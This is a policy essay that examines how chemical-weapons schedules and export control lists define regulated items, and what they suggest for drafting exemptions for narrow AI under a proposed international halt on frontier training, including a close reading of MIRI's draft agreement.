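# Dual-use control lists as templates for defining exempt AI under a halt on frontier training

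## What is a control list, and why would a halt on AI training need one?

A control list is an agreed list of goods, materials, software and technical know-how whose production or transfer requires a declaration, a licence or an inspection. Governments write such lists because many things that go into weapons also have ordinary uses. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, can serve a pesticide factory or a nerve-gas plant. Arms control specialists call these dual-use items. Most trade in them is harmless, and banning it all would do a great deal of damage, so states have spent decades agreeing, entry by entry, on which items need closer scrutiny.

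Some researchers want governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually with an exemption for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one domain or task, such as reading X-rays or driving a car. They rarely explain how an official would tell a narrow system from a general one. Four international regimes have long drawn lines of this kind: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group.

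### The four regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 member states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Each state must write these obligations into its own law, as the United States did in 1998. An annex sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. A company that makes a scheduled chemical above a set quantity reports it to its government, which declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's inspectors can then visit the plant. The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules, because the treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for one of a few permitted purposes.

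In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could end up in a bomb. In response, the main supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments. It keeps two lists. The Trigger List holds items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and selling one triggers a requirement for International Atomic Energy Agency inspections in the buyer's country. The Dual-Use List dates from 1992, after a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bought unlisted industrial goods and tried to build Trigger List equipment with them. An exporter of anything on either list needs a licence from its own government. The group is voluntary, its guidelines are not legally binding, and it does not approve or refuse sales.

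The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and the widest range of dual-use goods, from special materials and machine tools to electronics, computers, lasers and marine equipment. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which Western states had restricted exports to the communist bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page names 42 participating states, including Russia and the United States. They make decisions by consensus, and each is solely responsible for granting or refusing licences. A guide on the website of the World Trade Organization (WTO) describes their decisions as politically binding, but a new entry has no legal force in any member state until that state writes it into national law, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Non-members can also use the lists. Israel never joined, but its export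 control law refers to both Wassenaar lists.

The Australia Group tries to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons by controlling exports of what is needed to make them. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators found that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Its 43 participants are 42 countries and the European Union. They share lists of chemical ingredients, production equipment, and disease-causing organisms and toxins, and each participant requires a licence to export anything on the lists. Like the two other supplier groups, it is not based on a treaty. China, which any halt on AI training would have to include, belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention but has not joined Wassenaar or the Australia Group.

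### What a halt on frontier training would forbid

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of its arithmetic steps. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and so far most of them have come from the largest training runs. A halt on frontier training would therefore forbid new runs above some size. Most versions would still let people use existing models.

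No such halt is in force as of early December 2026. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in October that the governments of the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Companies have, however, imposed a handful of pauses on themselves. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and on 30 November Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model (the first and most expensive stage) from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a federal law, but has so far offered only principles for it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research continues inside the company, so even this six-week delay at one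 firm has an exemption based on size.

A halt imposed by law would need a much better list, because the tools for enforcing it don't distinguish well between kinds of AI. A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic a training run does, not what the run is for, so training on driving footage uses up the allowance just as training on internet text does. Controls built into hardware may be even less selective. Nautilus describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers to stop making chips that can train new frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and to make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Neither a hospital training a new tumour detector nor OpenAI training a new chatbot could use such a chip.

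### The draft agreement from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has published one of the most detailed draft agreements for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the rules, and an Executive Council, at first just those two countries, could veto its decisions. The draft sorts training runs into bands by size.

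| Size of training run | Ordinary rule | What a carve-out could change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval | Nothing to change |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only | Approval becomes the presumption |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Run allowed under the Technical Body's oversight |

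A small laboratory could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. The upper threshold of 10^24 is deliberately below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24. The limit for further training of models built before the agreement is lower, at 10^23.

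Many specialised systems would fall into the bottom band and need no exemption. This partly addresses the worry about collateral damage, though perhaps less so over time, because the thresholds can change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the draft's restrictions on research, holding capability constant would mean lowering the 10^24 threshold to about 10^23 within roughly two years, and each reduction would put more specialised runs in the forbidden band.

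The draft offers a carve-out clause for those runs. The Technical Body may authorise exceptions for safety testing, driverless cars, medical technology and anything else that its chief official, the Director-General, has "deemed safe", unless a member of the Executive Council objects. The three named fields are only examples, so exceptions depend on the Director-General's judgement of what is safe. The clause gives applicants no property to measure and no numerical limit to stay under. "Medical technology" is also ambiguous, since it covers a small program that finds fractures and arguably a large general language model that a company sells to hospitals. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, the clause covers specialised runs "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes", which adds the word "narrow" without defining it.

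The nearest thing in the draft to a control list is a whitelist of AI techniques that the Technical Body would keep. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on it. The whitelist would do little to separate narrow systems from general ones, because the two can share nearly all their methods. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also works on protein sequences and images. The draft's definition of methods includes the selection of training data, so a whitelist could conceivably specify what kinds of data a run may use, but Scher and colleagues do not take that step.

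The other provision concerns research. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. It permits and encourages application-specific research "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. There is no agreed scale for general cognitive capabilities, and the draft doesn't provide one. A neighbouring paragraph words the condition differently and leaves unrestricted any research that does not advance such capabilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI being artificial superintelligence). A project that made models slightly more capable in general, but nowhere near superhuman, would therefore be unrestricted under that paragraph but not covered by the permission. The permission also covers only research, so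 a drug-discovery team would still need a carve-out to train a model above 10^24 FLOP.

It would be unfair to call all this an oversight, since Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration, call their numbers guesses and expect annexes to settle the details. They would also rather limit AI by what it can do than by how much computation went into it, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An exemption for narrow systems has the same problem, since an official has to grant it before the run starts. Still, they add bracketed notes in several places saying that an annex must define a term precisely (AI chips, for one), and the carve-outs have no such note. Their precedents have a similar gap. They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom for controls on chips. For the article on training, they cite treaties with numerical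 caps, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, but no precedent for deciding what to exempt.

The gap matters more because the draft defines AI so widely. The definition covers any computer system whose tasks call for "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", whether in the physical world, in society or online. The drafters call this "possibly too broad" and say it should not cover obviously safe things like spellcheck or image recognition. They kept it broad because a definition confined to machine learning might push researchers towards some other kind of AI that the ban missed. For training, the 10^22 floor limits the harm, because spellcheckers fall far below it. The research restrictions have no such floor, so only the vague permission for application-specific work exempts safe research.

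These clauses are unsettled, and another version of the text differs on several of them. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of that version requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for a carve-out and has no whitelist of techniques. In the middle band, it treats thirty days without a response from the authority as approval, whereas Scher and colleagues require written consent. Article VIII omits the permission for application-specific research.

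An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has no exemption. Its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure Scher and colleagues use, and regulation starts at 10^21. The two bans are not quite equivalent, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher. Miotti's ban covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, and the treaty defines AI to include any "set of techniques, including machine learning, that is designed to approximate a cognitive task". Its obligations make no exception for medical or driving models. States may add their own rules for particular domains, but those rules cannot lift the cap. Miotti mentions narrowness once, in defining artificial general intelligence as human-level ability not "constrained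 to a narrow or specific domain of expertise", and does not define where a domain ends.

### The default rule

Every list needs a default rule that determines whether unlisted items are allowed or forbidden. Control lists and exemptions differ in this rule.

Under export control, an item that is not on the list normally needs no export licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes its practice as "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception". Since 2004, however, the group's governments have undertaken to require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for nuclear explosive activity, a rule known as a catch-all control.

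An exemption from a ban works the opposite way, because whatever it leaves out stays forbidden. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, except what a commission chose to release. Their own draft allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP unless another rule forbids them, and forbids larger runs until inspectors approve them. Under its definitions, any unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that trained a weather model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP without an exemption would therefore be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

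Using a control list as a template for exemptions changes the effect of drafting mistakes. If drafters leave an item off an export control list, companies can export it. If they leave weather models out of an exemption, nobody may train a large one until the text is amended. A vague entry on a control list restricts too much, and exporters complain until governments tighten it. A vague exemption permits too much, and the companies that benefit have no reason to complain. For example, an exemption for "medical technology" could let any developer with a hospital among its customers continue frontier training.

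## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention tell permitted chemistry from forbidden chemistry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines what it forbids in Article II. Its three schedules determine only what companies must declare and which plants inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can routinely visit. Every scheduled chemical is legal to make for some purpose, and an unscheduled chemical can still be a chemical weapon.

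### The general purpose criterion

In the current text of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. This includes chlorine, rat poison and many medicines. Article II classes all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

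The convention permits four purposes. The broadest is peaceful use, which covers industry, agriculture, research, medicine and an open-ended category of "other peaceful purposes". The second is protective use, meaning work on defences against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks. The third is military use that has nothing to do with chemical weapons and does not rely on poisoning people, such as burning a toxic fuel to propel a rocket. The fourth is law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

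Whether the Convention permits the use of tear gas depends on the purpose. Police may use it on rioters at home, but each member state undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare. Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but does not define law enforcement. The word "including" suggests that the term covers more than riot control, but the article does not specify how much more.

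The clause on types and quantities gives officials something they can check. If the rule depended on intention alone, a weapons programme could escape it by calling itself pesticide research. Suppose a company says it holds ricin, a poison from castor beans, to develop a cancer drug. That explanation is plausible for two grams but not for 200 kilograms, however sincere its directors are, because no drug project needs that much.

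This works because chemists know roughly how much of a substance a given purpose takes. OPCW inspectors depend on the same knowledge when they check that a laboratory's output is "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". An official applying a similar clause to AI would need to know how much computation a tumour detector or a driving model takes. MIRI's carve-out for medical technology specifies a purpose but no amount, and the amount is the part of the rule that is easiest to abuse.

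The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test. According to an article-by-article analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it bans germs and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The biological treaty has no schedules and no inspectorate, so its members have little besides the purpose test to rely on.

### The three schedules

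The treaty's Annex on Chemicals contains the schedules, along with a note that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". It also gives guidelines for deciding which schedule a chemical belongs in:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons or pose a high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are on it.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. It lists three toxic chemicals (amiton, PFIB and BZ) and a longer set of precursors. Inspection guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 2 chemicals as having "limited commercial use".
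- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons or pose some risk, but that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are on it.

The guidelines contain no numbers and use different verbs to grade the danger. A Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, while the properties of a Schedule 2 chemical "could" and those of a Schedule 3 chemical "might". States only have to take the criteria "into account", so two governments could apply them honestly and put the same chemical in different schedules.

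The Convention tends to control a chemical more lightly when industry uses it in large volumes, even if the chemical is deadly. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, but chemical companies make so much of it that closely supervising every user would be unworkable. This would be a bad principle to copy for AI, because the models with the largest commercial market are the general ones that a halt is meant to stop.

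Some entries in the annex's schedules name a single chemical. Others describe a family, and every possible member counts as listed unless an entry exempts it. The schedules therefore cover some molecules that nobody has made, but only in families the drafters already knew about.

### Limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

For Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty adds a set of rules that work like an exemption from a ban. No member state may produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use them unless it meets four conditions:

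- The chemicals go to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. General industry, agriculture and law enforcement, which Article II permits for other chemicals, are missing from this shorter list.
- Their types and quantities are strictly limited to what those purposes can justify.
- The country holds no more than one tonne in total at any time.
- The country acquires no more than one tonne in any year, counting production, transfers from abroad and withdrawals from old weapons stocks.

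The one-tonne limit applies to the combined weight of all Schedule 1 chemicals, so a kilogram of ricin uses up as much of the allowance as a kilogram of VX, regardless of which is more dangerous. A FLOP threshold is similarly crude because it counts computation regardless of how dangerous the resulting model is.

The treaty also limits where a country can make these chemicals. By default, each country may make them only at a "single small-scale facility" approved by its government. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessel limits on their first visit. These limits are useful because a tank's size is harder to falsify than a production record, and small tanks make it slow to produce a large stock in secret.

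The treaty allows three exceptions to production at the single facility:

| Where the work happens | Permitted purposes | Most it can make in a year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | National ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes, above 100 g |
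| Laboratories, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | None |

The laboratory exception gives up some oversight, but the loss is limited because it would take more than 10,000 laboratories, each producing just under the limit, to make a tonne. The wording leaves a small gap, since the rule for laboratories covers amounts below 100 grams and the rule for approved facilities covers amounts above 100 grams. Under a literal reading, anyone making exactly 100 grams would have to do so at the single national facility.

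Stricter rules apply when Schedule 1 chemicals cross a border. A country may send them only to another member state, which may not pass them on to a third. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. In 1999, after the treaty was already in force, this notice rule was relaxed for transfers of five milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a toxin that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. If the purpose is medical or diagnostic, governments may give notice as late as the moment of transfer. The exemption is limited by substance, amount and purpose, and it removes only the waiting period.

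### Schedules 2 and 3, and everything else

The other schedules have no national ceiling and no list of approved facilities. Companies can make as much as a permitted purpose requires, and the quantity thresholds determine only who must report and who is inspected. A plant site must be declared if any plant on it exceeds the declaration threshold.

| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
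|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The schedules also differ in which activities and years count. A plant must declare its Schedule 2 activity if the total it produced, processed or consumed passed the threshold in any of the previous three years, or if it expects to pass it in the next one. For Schedule 3, only production counts, over the previous year and the coming one. A factory that buys 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical as an ingredient therefore does not have to declare its plant, although its government still reports national totals for production, imports and exports.

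Inspections become lighter in the same order. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last up to 96 hours. On the first visit, inspectors assess how dangerous the chemicals are, how much the site stores and how easily someone could convert the plant to make and bottle toxic chemicals. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites by weighted random selection, gives five days' notice and stays no more than 24 hours.

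The treaty also has a residual category for unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", roughly meaning carbon compounds with an identifiable name and formula. A country must declare a site if it made more than 200 tonnes of them in total the year before, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. These rules cover many ordinary factories, so the treaty limits inspections. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites can together receive at most three inspections plus five per cent of the number of such sites declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 declared sites, so each additional site lowers the chance that inspectors will visit any particular one.

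Mixtures need their own rule because many ordinary products contain traces of scheduled chemicals. For Schedules 2 and 3, a company generally doesn't have to declare a mixture containing a low concentration of the chemical unless the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery would pose a risk. The treaty leaves the percentage to guidelines approved by the Conference, the assembly of all member states. Schedule 1 has no equivalent exemption for mixtures. However, under Article II, a plant does not count as a chemical weapons production facility merely because its lawful work produces a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product, provided that the chemical is no more than three per cent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

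The test for mixtures is sensible to borrow because it concerns what someone could recover from the mixture. An official assessing an AI model would likewise need to know how easily a user could get general abilities out of it, even if the developer could describe it as 95 per cent medical by counting its training data.

### A laboratory that grows tenfold

Suppose a pharmaceutical laboratory makes 40 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year for drug research. It meets the general purpose criterion because the purpose is permitted and the amount is plausible for it. The four Schedule 1 conditions also apply, so the 40 grams count towards the country's one-tonne limit. Because the laboratory makes less than 100 grams, the treaty requires no declaration, OPCW inspection or special approval of the site, although the country's own law may be stricter.

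The laboratory could lose this freedom without making any more of the chemical. If it made the 40 grams to test protective suits, it would fall outside the laboratory exception, which excludes protective work. The company would then have to move production to the national facility or to the one other facility allowed for protective work. If the laboratory sent one gram to a partner abroad, both governments would have to notify the OPCW a month ahead. The 100-gram limit also covers all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, so making 60 grams each of two would exceed it.

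Now the drug shows promise, and the company wants to make 400 grams. The purpose hasn't changed, and neither have the general purpose criterion or the national tonne. What changes is the supervision:

1. The government must approve the facility.
2. At least 180 days before the work begins, the government must send OPCW the facility's name, location and a detailed technical description. In the United States the company must plan even further ahead. The declarations handbook on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires a technical description and a diagram at least 200 days before output passes 100 grams.
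3. The government and OPCW must conclude an agreement on inspection procedures before the larger operation starts.
4. OPCW carries out an initial inspection and then systematic ones, and can install monitoring instruments. Inspectors check that the laboratory makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities fit the stated purpose and that nothing goes elsewhere.
5. The government must send two declarations a year, one on the past year's activities and one on the coming year's plans. They cover how much the laboratory makes and for what purpose, and the report on the past year also covers what it used, stored and passed on.

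If output grew tenfold again, to four kilograms, the same rules would apply. A third tenfold increase, to 40 kilograms, would exceed the ten-kilogram limit, and the company would have to move production to the single national facility, with its small tanks.

The consequences of breaking these rules differ too. Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), inspectors who find Schedule 1 work missing from a declared facility's annual report on past activities record an "issue requiring further attention", ask the government to correct its declaration and keep the file open until it does. Failing the general purpose criterion is far more serious. If the chemical were meant for poisoning someone, 400 grams of it would be a weapon, and so would 40 grams.

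### Chemicals that no schedule names

If a chemist designs a new nerve agent that belongs to none of the listed families, Article II covers it immediately. The agent is a chemical weapon in any quantity because it is toxic and the chemist intends it to kill, and no committee has to classify it first. This is a considerable strength in a treaty that has to last while chemistry advances.

However, a laboratory that makes the new agent does not have to declare it. Laboratories that make unscheduled chemicals have nothing to declare until output reaches tens or hundreds of tonnes, and even then the declaration does not name the chemicals. It gives the site's name, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants and a range for total output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. As exceptions, governments must name every chemical they hold for riot control, none of which is on a schedule,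 and declare any chemical weapons they own and any plant that has made them since 1946. Under Article II, such plants include those with equipment for making any chemical, scheduled or not, that can serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. But a cheating government would presumably leave all of this out of its declarations.

The Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule until states added them in 2020, so the treaty gave OPCW no routine way of knowing about work on them. Such work could have been legal, for example research on antidotes. OPCW's 2020 guidance gave governments until 2 October to declare facilities that were already working with the newly listed chemicals but had never been declared.

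So the criterion lets states condemn a new agent once they have found it, but does little to help them find it. They rely on intelligence, national police and challenge inspections to find new agents. A member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another, and these inspections are not subject to the annual limits on routine visits.

An exemption for AI that depended only on purpose would have the same weakness. A developer could train a general model, call it a medical one and go unnoticed unless something else required a report. MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring a report on every run above 10^22 FLOP, whatever its purpose. The chemical treaty similarly lists factories by tonnage, whichever chemicals they make, although a small weapons laboratory would fall far below the thresholds.

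### What OPCW's working group on AI concluded

AI may widen the gap between what Article II forbids and what the schedules cover, because software can now propose new toxic molecules in large numbers. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary working group of the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, finds that there are "thousands of potential analogues" of known chemical warfare agents that may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

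The report cites a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known warfare agents. These were only predictions, and the working group notes that would-be weapon makers have historically also needed ingredients, special equipment and a great deal of hands-on experience. But it thinks that AI planning tools now supply part of that experience. It also describes automated laboratories that customers can operate over the internet, which could in principle let someone design a molecule and have it made without handling any ingredients. Governments that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity.

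The group suggests that OPCW explore AI tools to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, including ways of making them from unscheduled ingredients, and to predict how toxic, stable and detectable they would be. None of its 16 recommendations is to change the schedules. Detection is a practical problem because instruments identify a substance by comparing its readings with a reference library, and the libraries cover only a fraction of existing molecules. Software can now predict the readings for a molecule that nobody has made, which might let inspectors recognise a new agent the first time they encounter it.

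The group also wants OPCW to list warning signs of misuse outside the chemical plant, such as unusual queries to synthesis-planning software, or someone making new variants of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It recommends an up-to-date list of companies that offer such software, with special attention to those that don't check who their users are. These measures are modest, partly because, as the report acknowledges, OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

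Leaving the schedules alone is defensible. Article II already covers the new molecules, and somebody secretly making a nerve agent would not declare it because it was listed. Adding thousands of entries would mostly create paperwork for honest laboratories. But listing a chemical gives inspectors something definite to look for, and failing to declare production of it above the reporting threshold breaks the rules whatever the chemical is for. I think the case for leaving the schedules alone is weaker once there is evidence that someone has made a molecule than when it exists only as a prediction.

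The 2022 experiment is also a problem for anyone who wants to exempt narrow AI. A drug-discovery model is narrow by almost any definition and has an obviously permitted purpose, yet its users turned it to a forbidden one. Designers of a halt aimed at superintelligence might accept that risk, since a model that designs poisons is still not general. But the chemical treaty can allow a laboratory 40 grams partly because that amount limits the harm the laboratory could do if its purpose changed. A trained model has no comparable limit, because its owner can copy it and run it as often as the available computers allow.

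## How do export control lists describe an item in numbers?

The chemical schedules mostly identify chemicals by name or family. That would not work for steel, lathes or computers, which manufacturers sell in thousands of varieties, only a few of them useful to a weapons programme. Export control lists therefore describe most goods by properties that an engineer can measure. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that it is possible to define the items, to know whom to guard against, and to control transfers. An exemption for narrow AI would also depend on being able to define the exempt items.

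### The parts of an entry

National lists merge the entries of the international regimes into one catalogue. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has ten numbered categories of dual-use goods, from nuclear materials (0) through electronics (3) and computers (4) to aerospace (9). A code letter marks each entry that came from a regime, such as A for the Australia Group or W for Wassenaar. Each category has five lettered groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology, meaning know-how (E). The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List* (2026) uses the same groups. The European Union also follows this scheme, in which the code 4A506 refers to a piece of computer equipment.

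The regimes' own lists use different numbering systems, but their entries have much the same parts. The table breaks down two entries from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), which the group updated in July 2025.

| Part | Maraging steel (2.C.11) | Lathes (1.B.2.a) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Materials | Industrial equipment |
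| Item | Maraging steel | Machine tools for turning that can take computer control of two or more axes at once |
| Parameter | Ultimate tensile strength | Positioning accuracy along any straight axis |
| Unit | Megapascals (MPa) | Micrometres (µm) |
| Threshold | 1,950 or more | Less than 6 |
| Test method | At 293 K (20 °C) | ISO 230/2, 1988 edition |
| Technical notes | Strength before or after heat treatment | Which axes count |

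Maraging steel is a very strong alloy used in aircraft, tooling and the fast-spinning rotors of uranium centrifuges. The entry covers any maraging steel "'capable of' an ultimate tensile strength of 1950 MPa or more at 293 ...". Ultimate tensile strength is the pulling force per unit of cross-section at which a material breaks. At 1,950 MPa, a rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre could hold up nearly 20 tonnes, about four times what ordinary structural steel could hold. The entry fixes the temperature because steel weakens as it gets hotter, so a seller could otherwise quote a lower figure measured at a high temperature.

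The words "capable of" matter as much as the number. Maraging steel is fairly soft when it leaves the mill and becomes strong after a few hours of baking. If the entry covered only steel that was already strong, a company could export it soft and the customer could bake it. The technical note prevents this by defining "capable of" to include the steel both before and after heat treatment. An exemption for AI would need a similar provision, since a developer could submit a modest model for approval and then train it further.

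The term that names an item may also need a numerical definition. The European Union has another entry for maraging steel, 1C116, which comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restricts exports of missile parts. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), a technical note used to describe the carbon content of these steels as "very low". Since the amendments, the note has set a limit of 0.03 per cent by weight. A laboratory can check whether a steel meets this limit, which avoids disputes over what counts as "very low".

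### How to measure six micrometres

For machine tools, export control lists use positioning accuracy, which is how closely a machine's moving parts stop to where its program sent them. The threshold for lathes that can machine parts more than 35 mm across is 6 µm, roughly a twelfth of the width of a human hair.

A machine's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test conditions. A metre of steel grows by about 12 µm when it warms by one degree, so a change in temperature could move a large lathe across the control threshold. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of positioning accuracy therefore requires the machine and the measuring instruments to stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours before the test and during it. The tester keeps the slides moving during those hours, uses instruments at least four times as accurate as the machine should be, and holds the supply voltage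 to within ten per cent of its normal value. The machine must also be tested with any correction devices or software that the maker will export with it. Otherwise a company could test a lathe without its correction software and get a less accurate result, which could take the lathe outside the controls.

The entry even gives the date of the standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has revised its test since 1988, and the same lathe could get a different figure under a later edition. If the entry left out the date, an identical machine might need a licence in one country and not in another.

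The group lets a manufacturer test five machines of a model instead of every one, average the results for each axis and use the averages for the whole model, if the national authorities accept them. This saves a great deal of work but is less precise. If a model averages 6.3 µm, some individual machines will be better than 6 µm and still leave without a licence. When a lathe or milling machine has a stated accuracy between 6 and 8 µm, just outside the entry on this measure, the group wants the builder to reaffirm the figure every 18 months. For grinding machines, which have a stricter threshold of 4 µm, the range is 4 to 6 µm.

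So the test uses the manufacturer's own measurements, taken under conditions that another laboratory could repeat. That is a reasonable minimum for any figure a company supplies about its own product, including figures an AI developer gives to support a claim that its model performs poorly at everything except reading X-rays.

### Names, properties and functions

Some entries need no measurement. Entry 2.C.6 gives only the name and formula of chlorine trifluoride (ClF3), a violently reactive gas that can be used to process uranium and to clean chip-making equipment. Under a general note, an entry with no further specification covers every variety of the item. Entry 2.C.6 sets no minimum purity or quantity, so an official only has to establish what the substance is.

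The Australia Group names bacteria, viruses and toxins in the same way. The names must be worded carefully. In 2025 the European Union changed "botulinum toxins" to "botulinum neurotoxins" in the entry that includes them, which limits the control to the toxins that attack nerves. A larger weakness is that a name covers only what its drafters knew about, as the Novichok agents showed. This problem is worse for AI, because the models an exemption would need to name do not exist yet.

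Other entries describe what an item does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls any plant for producing, recovering or handling tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, regardless of the plant's size. This works because tritium has few uses and a tritium plant is hard to confuse with anything else. The same is not true of the "medical technology" in MIRI's carve-out.

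Drafters can also use a number as evidence of an item's function. Entry 1.A.4 covers certain remote manipulators, the mechanical arms operators use to handle material inside hot cells (heavily shielded rooms for radioactive work). It applies to arms that can reach through or over the top of a hot-cell wall at least 0.6 m thick. Few people need to work through a wall that thick unless the material behind it is very dangerous, so the thickness is better evidence of an arm's purpose than the buyer's own description.

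The group has also had to distinguish general machines from single-purpose ones. Its entry for robots covers those built to handle explosives or withstand intense radiation, and it relies on a definition of "robot". Under that definition, a robot must be "multifunctional" and have "user-accessible programmability", which means that the user can insert, change or replace its programs without rewiring it. An arm that repeats a sequence fixed by pins or cams doesn't qualify, even if a mechanic can adjust the pins. "Multifunctional" is vague, and the definition depends mostly on the test of programmability.

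That test would be strict if drafters applied it to AI. Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually retrain it for another task, so a tumour detector would count as programmable once its developer released the weights. A detector that hospitals could use only through the developer's website might pass. The test is more definite than the word "narrow", but it concerns what a user can change, and a halt must also account for what the developer can change.

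### Why entries join their conditions with "and"

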